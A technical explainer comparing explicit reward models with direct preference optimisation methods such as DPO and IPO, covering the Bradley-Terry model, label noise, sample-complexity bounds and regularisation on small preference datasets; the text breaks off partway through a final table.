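# Reward models and direct preference fitting on small, noisy preference datasets

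## How preference comparisons train a reward model or a policy

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text, and then to imitate demonstrations written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference learning comes after these steps, and it uses comparisons because judging responses is easier than writing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that for qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness there is seldom one correct response that a model could copy, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer.

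Two families of methods train on such comparisons. A two-stage method first fits a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the language model (the "policy") to produce responses that score well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this approach up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using Atari games and simulated robots. They asked a human rater for 700 comparisons for each robotics task. Direct preference fitting trains the policy on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Its best-known form is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for the two-stage method. Both families can start from the same data and the same assumption about how people choose. Researchers disagree about which generalises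 better when there are few comparisons or some of the labels are wrong.

### One comparison and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered with only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 said the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response.

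That label carries very little information. The annotator may have cared about the right name, the full sentence or the word of caution, and this pair alone is not enough to distinguish a preference for true answers from a preference for long ones. How a method handles new prompts depends on how it resolves such ambiguities.

To learn from labels of this kind, a method needs some link between the quality of two responses and the chance that a person prefers one of them. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

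P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins. Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, however many are collected. The derivation of DPO relies on predictions staying the same under such shifts.

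### The explicit reward model

An explicit reward model is a language model with its final layer, the one that produces next-token probabilities, replaced by a "head" that outputs a single number. It takes in the prompt together with the complete response. The number is a weighted sum of internal features, of which there are 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model. Training minimises the negative log-probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the observed labels. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

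loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The quantity inside σ is the margin, the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. If only the head is trained, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Engineers usually train the layers below the head as well.

The second stage trains the policy π against these scores. Its objective has two parts:

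maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with responses y sampled from π

The first part is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures this departure as the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from π, and beta sets how heavily it is penalised. A reward model is accurate only for responses somewhat like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. If the penalty is too weak, the policy tends to over-optimise, meaning that further training raises the learned reward while true quality falls. Sampling text is not differentiable, so two-stage methods usually use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and updates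 the policy in small, bounded steps.

### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

The objective above has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, derives it line by line. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average, over the policy's own responses, of

log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one, and the expression then becomes a KL divergence between π and the rescaled reference, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore the rescaled reference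 itself:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The best policy produces the better response 73% of the time when beta is 1 and 99.995% of the time when beta is 0.1.

The formula is of little direct use for a real language model, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

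r(x, y) = β log [ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, which can be computed from a policy and its reference. The second term causes the difficulty, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference. In the two-response example with β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 instead of 1 and 0. Each is too low by log Z(x), which is 0.62, so the difference between them is still exactly 1.

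DPO then puts the policy under training in the place of the optimal one and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the scalar head's output. Computing it requires four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution loses no generality. The theorem is about policies in general, so it doesn't establish what a particular network can represent or what it will learn from a few hundred pairs.

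### The loss at three margins

Both losses scale the training update on a pair by σ(−margin), the probability that the current reward assigns to the opposite label.

| Margin | Probability given to the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.88 |

In a reward model, the update raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one. In DPO, the update pushes their log-probabilities apart and is scaled by a further factor of beta. A DPO run normally begins with the policy equal to its reference, so every pair starts in the first row of the table. To reach a margin of 2 with beta at 0.1, the log-ratio of chosen to rejected must rise by 20, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 485 million. Over a hundred tokens, that is an average rise of 0.2 per token.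 Since the loss depends only on the difference, training can also reach that margin while both probabilities fall, if the rejected one falls faster. Lambert notes that the probability of the chosen response can drift down like this in real runs.

The last two rows also show that mislabelled pairs get the most weight when the learner already ranks the responses correctly. Suppose the learner scores the truly better response 2 higher. If the label is correct, the pair has a weight of 0.12 in the next update. If the label is reversed, the margin is −2 and the weight is 0.88, about seven times as large. The weight never reaches zero on a correctly ranked pair, so margins can grow without bound on pairs that have only one label.

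### Overfitting and the ways a label can be wrong

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training pairs but gets worse on pairs it has not seen. This happens easily with small preference datasets. A linear head with 4,096 weights can fit any labelling of 4,096 pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent, and it fits wrong labels as easily as right ones. DPO and most reward models train the full network, which adds billions of adjustable parameters.

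The standard check is to hold out some pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, holding out 1/e of the data (about 37%) for each, and tuned a penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Language-model researchers more often report held-out preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the loss also depends on its size, so a reward with large margins in the wrong direction on a few pairs can have good accuracy but a poor loss.

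Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and a loss of 0.69, and even a sensible model's loss can be close to 0.69 on human labels. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a model that predicted 1,812 human preferences from the summed reward of each option had a held-out loss of 0.62.

Some labels will be wrong. The flip rate, epsilon, is the share of labels that are reversed, but two datasets with the same epsilon can pose quite different problems. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) separated the main kinds of error by building simulated teachers, each with one defect, for robot-control tasks.

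One teacher makes random errors. It knows the right answer but reverses it with a probability of 10%, however obvious the comparison. With enough data, these flips weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it. Where the true margin is 2, a flip rate of 10% lowers the probability of the correct label from 88% to 80%, so a learner with unlimited data would estimate a margin of 1.4. With only 200 pairs, about 20 labels are flipped, and a flexible learner can memorise them all instead of averaging them out. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this kind of error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers would be right by luck, so this corresponds to a flip rate of 5%.

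Another teacher in *B-Pref* follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so it errs mostly on close pairs. It contradicts the true ranking on 45% of pairs with a margin of 0.2 and on fewer than 2% of pairs with a margin of 4. Both losses assume this kind of noise, so a learner doesn't need to correct for it, though it may need many comparisons to rank nearly equal options. Human raters show a somewhat similar pattern. In a summarisation test by Rafailov and colleagues, people agreed with each other 65% of the time when two systems were fairly evenly matched and 87% when one was much worse.

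A third defect is systematic bias. The "myopic" teacher overweights the end of each clip, so that what happened ten steps earlier counts for about a third as much as the final moment. Its errors all lean the same way, so more data reinforces the bias. Language models used as judges can be biased in a similar way. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when simply asked for the better summary, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With that prompt, it gave one system a win rate of 47% against another. A prompt that also asked for concision raised the figure to 54%, and human raters put it at 58%, so the bias was large enough to change the winner.

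Annotators can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise and values, and a single reward fitted to their pooled labels must treat part of that difference as noise.

### What separates a DPO run from a two-stage run

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with the classic pipeline in a table, and three of the differences are relevant to generalisation.

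A reward model and a DPO-trained policy compute the reward from different parts of the network. A reward model's scalar head can score a response as a whole, after the network has processed all of it. DPO's implicit reward is the sum, over tokens, of the log-ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. To score "Jacob Zuma" lower, a DPO-trained policy has to lower the probability of "Jacob", or of "Zuma" after "Jacob", and those same probabilities determine what it writes. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the two forms "global" and "local" rewards and fits both with the same likelihood.

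DPO also involves fewer training stages. It fits a policy to the labels in one supervised stage, whereas the classic pipeline fits a reward model, freezes it and then optimises a policy against it.

DPO and PPO also differ in the responses they train the policy on. The original form of DPO uses a fixed set, often sampled from another model months earlier. PPO uses on-policy data, which is sampled from the policy as it trains, and the reward model can score these responses without further human labels.

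These features usually occur together, but they don't have to. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh samples, which then need labels. In the version that Swamy and colleagues tested, the policy produces 25 responses to each prompt, an explicit reward model ranks them, and the top and bottom responses become the new chosen and rejected pair. Other versions don't use a trained reward model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one in which a separate language model, prompted as an annotator, picks the better of two samples. *SAIL* (2026), which concerns image generation, describes methods that take the labels from the policy's own implicit reward.

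| Method | Source of the preference signal | Responses | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Labels in the dataset | Fixed | DPO |
| PPO with a reward model | Explicit reward model | On-policy | PPO |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Explicit reward model | On-policy | DPO |
| Online DPO with an annotator model | Prompted language model | On-policy | DPO |
| Self-labelled online DPO | Policy's implicit reward | On-policy | DPO |

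Online DPO with a reward model is a two-stage method, despite its name. When it starts from a supervised fine-tuned model, the human labels influence the policy only through the scalar-head reward model, so the new preference pairs reflect both that model's correct judgments and its errors. The DPO loss replaces PPO in the classic pipeline. If such a run outperforms offline DPO, the explicit reward, the fresh samples or both may explain the gap. The DPO loss cannot explain it, because both runs use it.

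## The case for learning a reward model first

Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which two-stage methods, which train a reward model first, did better than offline methods such as DPO, and their own runs on summarisation had the same outcome. This is surprising because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from the preference pairs, and DPO can train on the same pairs. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, no computation on a dataset can yield more information about those preferences than the dataset contains. Fresh responses add no such information either when the reward model supplies their labels.

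One argument for learning a reward model first is that a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it, so a learner can recover the reward from fewer comparisons. If so, a reward model should be especially useful when comparisons are scarce.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues began by proving that, under idealised conditions, learning a reward model before the policy makes no difference. Their first equivalence theorem leaves out the reference policy and sets beta to 1, so the second stage maximises average reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)).

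Suppose the reward model can represent the log-probabilities of every policy in the class and nothing else. Its best fit to the labels must then be the log-probability of some policy, r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y | x). The second stage turns this back into

exp(r̂(x, y)) / Σ exp(r̂(x, y′)) = π̂(y | x) / Σ π̂(y′ | x) = π̂(y | x)

where the sums run over all responses y′. The last step holds because a policy's probabilities add up to one. Direct fitting would also have chosen π̂, since it maximises the same likelihood over the same rewards. The second theorem puts the reference policy back. The two-stage method and DPO again share an optimum, provided that the policy class contains the policy that best fits the labels out of all possible policies.

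Both theorems require that the reward and policy classes match and that training finds the exact optimum. They don't require a large dataset, good coverage of likely responses or correct labels, so with 200 pairs, 20 of them mislabelled, both routes would still produce the same policy.

On a small dataset, a flexible network can fit every label and its margins can then grow without bound, so there may be no optimum. Many different rewards fit the pairs almost perfectly, and the result depends on which of them training approaches. The equivalence theorems don't determine which one that will be, and the argument for learning a reward model first starts from this gap.

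### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues tested five other explanations for the gap, found none sufficient, and proposed that it arises on problems where judging a response is easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model that ranks two routes only has to check whether each one reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to pick the right direction in every cell.

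By a standard argument in learning theory, a learner needs fewer examples to find a good function when it has fewer candidates to choose among. This argument does not by itself favor learning a reward model first, because engineers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so there are as many candidate rewards as candidate policies. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that large networks trained by gradient descent learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. They list several mechanisms that might produce this bias but do not commit to any.

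On this account, the first stage settles on a simple reward and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search the whole policy class. A further theorem formalizes this by showing that, if the reward comes from a restricted set, the two-stage method returns the same policy as maximum likelihood over the policies optimal for some reward in that set. This holds as long as the policy class can reproduce the ideal policy for the learned reward and the best restricted policy corresponds to a reward in the set. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose such a restriction on DPO directly.

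The theorem holds for any restricted set, simple or not. It doesn't show that people's preferences follow a simple reward, or that gradient descent will find one. For that, Swamy and colleagues rely on experiments in which they trained Pythia, a family of open models, to write summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as ones of equal size at picking the best of N sampled summaries, and much larger ones did no better. This suggests that scoring a summary takes less capacity than writing one.

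They also tested two tasks on which the advantage ought to disappear. In one, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan. Online DPO with a reward model had a win rate at most about one percentage point higher than offline DPO. In the other, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written one. To compute this reward, a model would need the human summary for every prompt, and it could then simply copy that summary. Online DPO did not improve on offline DPO in this task.

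Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first has another possible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word responses than full summaries, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and fresh samples add less. Razin and colleagues dispute the hypothesis itself in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, and their evidence belongs in the discussion of new prompts and reworded responses.

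Because the hypothesis is about sample size, the most relevant test for small datasets is Swamy and colleagues' experiment with smaller and smaller fractions of the summarisation data. The gap in win rate between online and offline DPO stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. The hypothesis implies no gap with unlimited data, and they take the steady gap to mean that even the full dataset was far too small to determine the policy. That is possible, but the reward model's advantage did not grow as comparisons became scarcer.

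### What a token-by-token policy has to encode

Swamy and colleagues argue that a policy is harder to learn than the reward it maximises, even though each determines the other, because the conversion is easy only from policy to reward. Getting from a reward to its best policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem, and a learner that fits the policy directly has to learn the solution to that problem from the labels. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out what that solution contains.

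A language model has to carry out the best policy, the rescaled reference, one token at a time:

π*(next token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(next token | text so far) · exp(q*(next token | text so far) / β)

For the last token of a response, q* equals the true reward. For any earlier token it is

q* = β log E[exp(q* of the following token / β)]

with the following token drawn from the reference policy. So q* is a kind of average, tilted towards good outcomes, of the rewards that the reference policy would go on to earn after choosing this token. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a quantity a value function.

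In the example about the South African president, suppose that a response has two words and let beta be 1. The reward depends only on the second word, and is 2 for "Ramaphosa" and 0 for "Zuma". The reference policy always follows "Cyril" with "Ramaphosa", but it follows "President" with "Ramaphosa" only 10% of the time. Then q* is 2 for "Cyril" and log(0.1 · e² + 0.9), or 0.49, for "President". The best policy has to multiply the reference policy's odds of "Cyril" over "President" by 4.5, although the first word doesn't affect the reward. If the reference policy followed "President" with "Ramaphosa" half the time, the factor would be 1.8. The policy's target therefore changes with the reference policy even when the reward stays the same.

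An explicit reward model has to represent only the rule about the second word, while the DPO policy also has to represent how the reference policy tends to continue from every point in a response. Shi and colleagues call this the "curse of value function". It arises because the policy writes token by token. If a policy chose whole responses in one step, with log-probabilities linear in the same features as the reward, the reward model and the policy would have the same ideal weights and need the same number of samples.

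### A sparse reward with a dense policy

A reward is sparse if it depends on only a few of the available features. Shi and colleagues built a task in which the reward is sparse and the policy's target is not. The policy writes two tokens, a and then b, and the true reward is

r*(a, b) = β · s·ψ(a) + β · ψ₁(a, b)

Here ψ(a) is a list of d features of the first token, and s holds their weights, only k of which are non-zero. The second term is a single feature of the pair, which Shi and colleagues define as ψ₁(a, b) = ψ₁(b) + u·ψ(a). The vector u is dense, meaning most or all of its d entries are non-zero. The reference policy's choice of second token does not depend on the first.

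The future value of a first token is then u·ψ(a) plus a constant. A reward model can leave this part to the second term, so the first-token weights it has to learn are s, which means estimating k numbers in unknown positions. A DPO policy has to account for future value when it chooses the first token, so its target is s + u, which means estimating d numbers.

Theorem 10 compares how well each can do with n labelled pairs when both already have the correct weights for the second token. It measures error as the average squared difference between the learned margin and the true margin on those pairs. Ignoring constants, the rates are:

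- k log d / n for a reward estimator that finds the best fit using at most k features;
- √(k log d / n) for a reward estimator with an ℓ1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero;
- d / n for DPO fitted by maximum likelihood.

The theorem also shows that once n is of order d², up to logarithmic factors, no method of estimating the policy's weights, including DPO, can guarantee an error below order d/n. The rates for the reward come from sparse estimation. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) proved in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that sparsity lowers the best achievable error for a reward from d/n to (k/n) · log(d/k).

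Theorem 11 extends the comparison to the policies by bounding how far each falls short of the best value of the penalised objective. For the two-stage method with the k-feature estimator, the shortfall is at most of order √(k log d / n) · √d. For DPO, it is at most of order d/√n and, once n is of order d², at least of order d²/n.

### Working the rates for 1,000 features

If d = 1,000, k = 50 and every constant is one, then k log d is about 345, or about a third of d. Setting k to 5% of d is reasonable because Shi and colleagues, citing Yao and colleagues, report that effective reward models on frozen features used between 4.2% and 7.5% of the features.

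| Preference pairs | Reward, best 50 features | Reward, ℓ1 penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00035 | 0.019 | 0.0010 |

DPO's rate is 2.9 times the best-50-features rate at every dataset size, so the reward learner would need about a third as many comparisons to reach the same error. With the sharper rate from Yao and colleagues, the ratio is 6.7. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the reported range of sparsity gives a ratio between 1.6 and 2.9. These savings are useful, but all are less than tenfold.

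To obtain the rate in the first column, a learner may have to search all of the roughly 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 features out of 1,000. The ℓ1 penalty is practical to compute, but its rate falls more slowly with n and is below d/n only for datasets smaller than d²/(k log d), which here is about 2,900 pairs. The lower bound for DPO applies only from about d², or a million pairs. These ranges don't overlap for any d and k, so Theorem 10 doesn't prove the practical estimator better than DPO at any dataset size. The slow rate may be due more to the proof than to the method, since Yao and colleagues obtain a near-optimal rate for the same penalty under mild further assumptions about the features.

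The requirement that n be of order d² matters even more for small datasets. Under the task's assumptions, the top row of the table cannot be a forecast for 1,000 pairs. Shi and colleagues limit the length of the feature vectors and spread their variation evenly over d directions, so the average squared true margin is of order 1/d, or 0.001. A model that gave every response the same score would therefore have an error of only about 0.001. The lower bound on DPO's error cannot be higher than that, so it cannot be 1.00 at 1,000 pairs or 0.10 at 10,000. The formula d/n falls to 0.001 only at a million pairs, where the proof begins to apply. The reward learner's best rate reaches 0.001 at about 345,000 pairs. With fewer pairs than that, the theorem does not guarantee that either method does better than a constant score.

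For the policies, the range is narrower still. At these sizes, the upper bound for the two-stage method is below the lower bound for DPO only up to about 2.9 million pairs. The lower bound holds only from about one million pairs, or from nearly seven million if the logarithmic factor in the formal statement is included. With constants set to one, the proven advantage therefore either covers only about one to 2.9 million pairs or is absent. It returns when d is larger and k stays the same.

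### What the sparse result depends on

The advantage in Theorem 10 comes from an estimator that favours sparse weights. If engineers fit the reward head by plain maximum likelihood, as they usually do, the guarantee for the reward is d/n, the same as for DPO. The result then applies to ordinary reward models only if gradient descent favours sparse or simple solutions without a penalty, which is the assumption Swamy and colleagues had to make.

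The task also helps the reward learner because the reward model automatically uses the vector u, which is part of the second token's features. Both learners have these features, but the floor for DPO is calculated as if u were unknown. If the DPO learner penalised departures from u rather than from zero, it would also reach the k log d / n rate, because its target, s + u, differs from u in only k places. A lemma in the appendix by Shi and colleagues covers this kind of relative sparsity. For a real language model nobody has u, because computing it would mean knowing the future value of every token in advance. In practice, a regularisation penalty that favours small or sparse weights suits a simple reward, but it can be the wrong penalty for the policy that maximises that reward.

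Other features of the task also make it less representative of language modelling. The second token repeats the first in every labelled response. Shi and colleagues say that their main theorems do not extend directly to three or more tokens, but they argue that the underlying mechanism does. The formula for q* supports this argument because it holds for responses of any length and does not assume linear features. Their experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, in which the explicit reward also performed better, is stronger evidence about small datasets than the theorems are.

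### Bounds that depend on reward and policy dimension

An earlier analysis locates the advantage in the number of features that each model uses. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assumed a reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. They measured how much true reward each trained policy loses compared with the best possible one. Leaving aside the cost of the penalty and factors for how well the data cover the features, the loss is of order

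- √(d_R / n) for the two-stage method;
- d_P / (βn) for DPO.

If beta is fixed, DPO's loss falls faster as n grows. With 1,000 features in both models and beta at 0.1, the formulas give the two-stage method a lower loss below 100,000 pairs and DPO a lower loss above that. But beta also sets how much the penalty reduces reward, and a designer can lower it as data accumulate. Nika and colleagues find that the best beta for DPO is of order √(d_P / n), which brings its loss to the same order. The two formulas then differ only in the number of features. If the reward needs 100 features and the policy 1,000, the two-stage method needs a tenth as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

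Nika and colleagues expect the reward to need fewer features than the policy mainly in sequential problems, where each action leads to a new state. Text generation is such a problem, since every token changes the context for the next. Their result therefore agrees with the value-function argument, but they assume the difference in dimension. Shi and colleagues give both models the same d features and derive the difference from the way a policy generates text.

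Nika and colleagues also conclude that the two-stage method has the smaller loss when n is less than d, which they describe as the usual situation for large language models. This is weak support for the small-data case. Rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1. With constants set to one, both formulas exceed 1 whenever n is below d and beta is no greater than 1, so neither rules out the worst possible policy. The DPO bound also holds only above a minimum sample size. If the feature vectors have limited length and cover all d_P directions, that minimum is at least of order d_P²/β, or ten million pairs in the example above. Even the crossover at 100,000 is therefore an extrapolation.

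All of these bounds assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, but a model simple enough to learn from a few hundred pairs may be too simple to do so. Nika and colleagues also consider a misspecified reward model, whose best linear approximation misses the true reward by up to ε. The two-stage guarantee then contains an extra 2ε that more comparisons cannot remove. DPO can avoid this term if the policy class still contains the best penalised policy, because the extra error in its bound shrinks as beta falls with growing n.

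## The case for direct fitting with better regularisation

Direct fitting can avoid the error that an overly simple reward model introduces, but it tends to overfit. Some researchers attribute the overfitting to the DPO loss rather than to the lack of a reward model, so they expect a better loss to fix it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that beta stops restraining a DPO policy on any pair whose labels all agree. Almost every pair in a small dataset meets this condition. The paper proposes a replacement loss, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO).

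### Unanimous labels and infinite margins

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one response beats another in every comparison only if its reward is infinitely higher. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two responses by exp(margin/β), where the margin is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. An infinite margin divided by any finite β is still infinite, so the policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero however strong the penalty is.

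Annotators seldom all prefer the same response, but a small sample can make them appear unanimous. Suppose that 80% of annotators would prefer one response to another. With ten labels, the most likely split is 8 to 2. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed share is either 100% or 0%.

The effect on the policy is easiest to follow through the log-ratio gap, h, which is the DPO margin divided by beta. If a share p of the labels on a pair favour y⁺, the DPO loss on that pair is lowest at

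h = (1/β) · log [p / (1 − p)]

With beta at 0.1 and labels split 8 to 2, the loss is lowest at a gap h of 13.9, where the policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by about a million. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the problem to the log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of beating a rival response. They show that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and the two-stage method both maximise the average log-odds minus the KL penalty. On that scale, raising p from 99% to 99.9% counts for slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. IPO replaces the log-odds with p itself. Since p cannot exceed 1, the gain from raising it is limited, and the penalty can always outweigh that gain.

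### The IPO loss on one pair

For a labelled pair, the new objective leads to a squared loss:

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

In the IPO loss, τ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, as β is in DPO. The derivation counts each preference pair in both orders. One order gives the gap h a target of 1/τ and the other a target of 0, so the loss is lowest when h is halfway between them, at 1/(2τ). Unlike the DPO loss, the IPO loss pushes h back down if training overshoots this value.

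With tau at 0.1, the target is 5. If labels split 8 to 2, eight pull the gap towards 5 and two towards −5, so the best fit is a gap of 3.

| Labels on the pair | Best gap, DPO (β = 0.1) | Change in odds | Best gap, IPO (τ = 0.1) | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 13.9 | × 1,000,000 | 3 | × 20 |
| 1 to 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 5 | × 148 |

The top row exaggerates how strongly IPO regularises compared with DPO, because beta and tau are on different scales. DPO with beta at 0.46 would also have a best gap of 3 on the split pair. Changing beta can't remove the difference in the bottom row, because DPO's best gap there is infinite at every value of beta.

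Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. In one, three labels ranked the responses a, b and c in that order. The DPO policy ended up choosing a every time, whatever the coefficient, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when tau was large. They trained for 18,000 steps in batches of nine, so training used each label about 54,000 times. Engineers usually train a language model on its preference data for only one or a few passes, so the toy problems show what DPO converges towards but not how close a normal run gets to it.

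A fixed target can also leave the policy favouring the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds the same amount to every log-ratio, whatever the reference model's starting preference. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of 8, or about 3,000 to 1. Over a hundred tokens, an average difference of only 0.08 per token produces a gap that large. If the IPO target is 5, a policy that meets it exactly will still favour the rejected response by 20 to 1. Lowering tau raises the target and fixes such pairs, but it weakens the penalty on all the others.

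Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that IPO can also respond to extra evidence in the wrong direction. If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, IPO with a target of 5 puts a gap of 10 between *a* and *c*. Adding a label that *a* beats *c* should strengthen the case for *a*, but it shrinks the gap to 6.7 because the new pair also has a target of 5.

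### Shared weights and short training runs

In a language model, the same weights determine the gap on every pair, so the gaps are not free to move independently, as the one-pair argument assumes they are. Suppose a policy can respond only to length, and its training data has ten pairs with one label each. The longer response is always longer by the same amount, and it wins on eight of the pairs. No pair has split labels, but across the ten pairs the labels favour the longer response 8 to 2, so the policy's best margin is finite.

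In a linear model, the margins can all grow without bound only if some setting of the weights ranks every training pair as labelled. A large network almost certainly has such a setting for a few hundred pairs. A larger dataset is more likely to contain similar pairs with opposite labels, which limit each other's margins. The infinite-margin argument is therefore strongest on small datasets.

Training time also matters. Fisch and colleagues say that beta can slow the optimiser's approach to an infinite gap but cannot change where it ends up. The slowing can be enormous. In the simplest case, with h as the only parameter and plain gradient descent in steps of fixed size, the time needed to reach a gap of h is proportional to

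(exp(βh) + βh − 1) / β²

Reaching a gap of 20 takes almost 600,000 times as long with beta at 1 as with beta at 0.1. Practical optimisers rescale their steps, which changes this figure, but beta can still restrain a short run even though it does not affect the limit.

The same formula explains why early stopping works. With beta fixed, a margin of 10 takes about 2,600 times as much training as a margin of 2. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as additional regularisation for DPO. The usual criterion for when to stop is validation accuracy, which is an imperfect guide to the quality of the policy.

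### What restrains an explicit reward model

An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss, so on a pair with one label, its loss is also minimised by an infinite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the two-stage method avoids this problem in practice because engineers underfit the reward model. Engineers do this by stopping training early or penalising large weights, as Christiano and colleagues did.

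Even a small penalty can work. Adding 0.005 times the squared margin to a reward model's usual loss lowers the best margin on a single-label pair from infinity to about 3.4. With the reward model then frozen, the second stage has a finite best gap of about 3.4/β, so β again controls the distance between the policy and its reference.

Regularising DPO does not require a separate reward model. An engineer can stop the run early, or penalise the distance between the policy's weights and the reference model's. These measures may work better on a reward model if the reward is simpler than the policy, but that is again the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues and does not follow from infinite margins.

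The two-stage method also applies a KL penalty to whatever the policy currently generates. This restraint is harder to copy in direct fitting because the DPO and IPO losses depend only on the two responses in each pair.

Consider a prompt with three possible responses, of which the dataset compares two.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Third response | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
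| Policy A | 0.795 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Policy B | 0.020 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1.50 |

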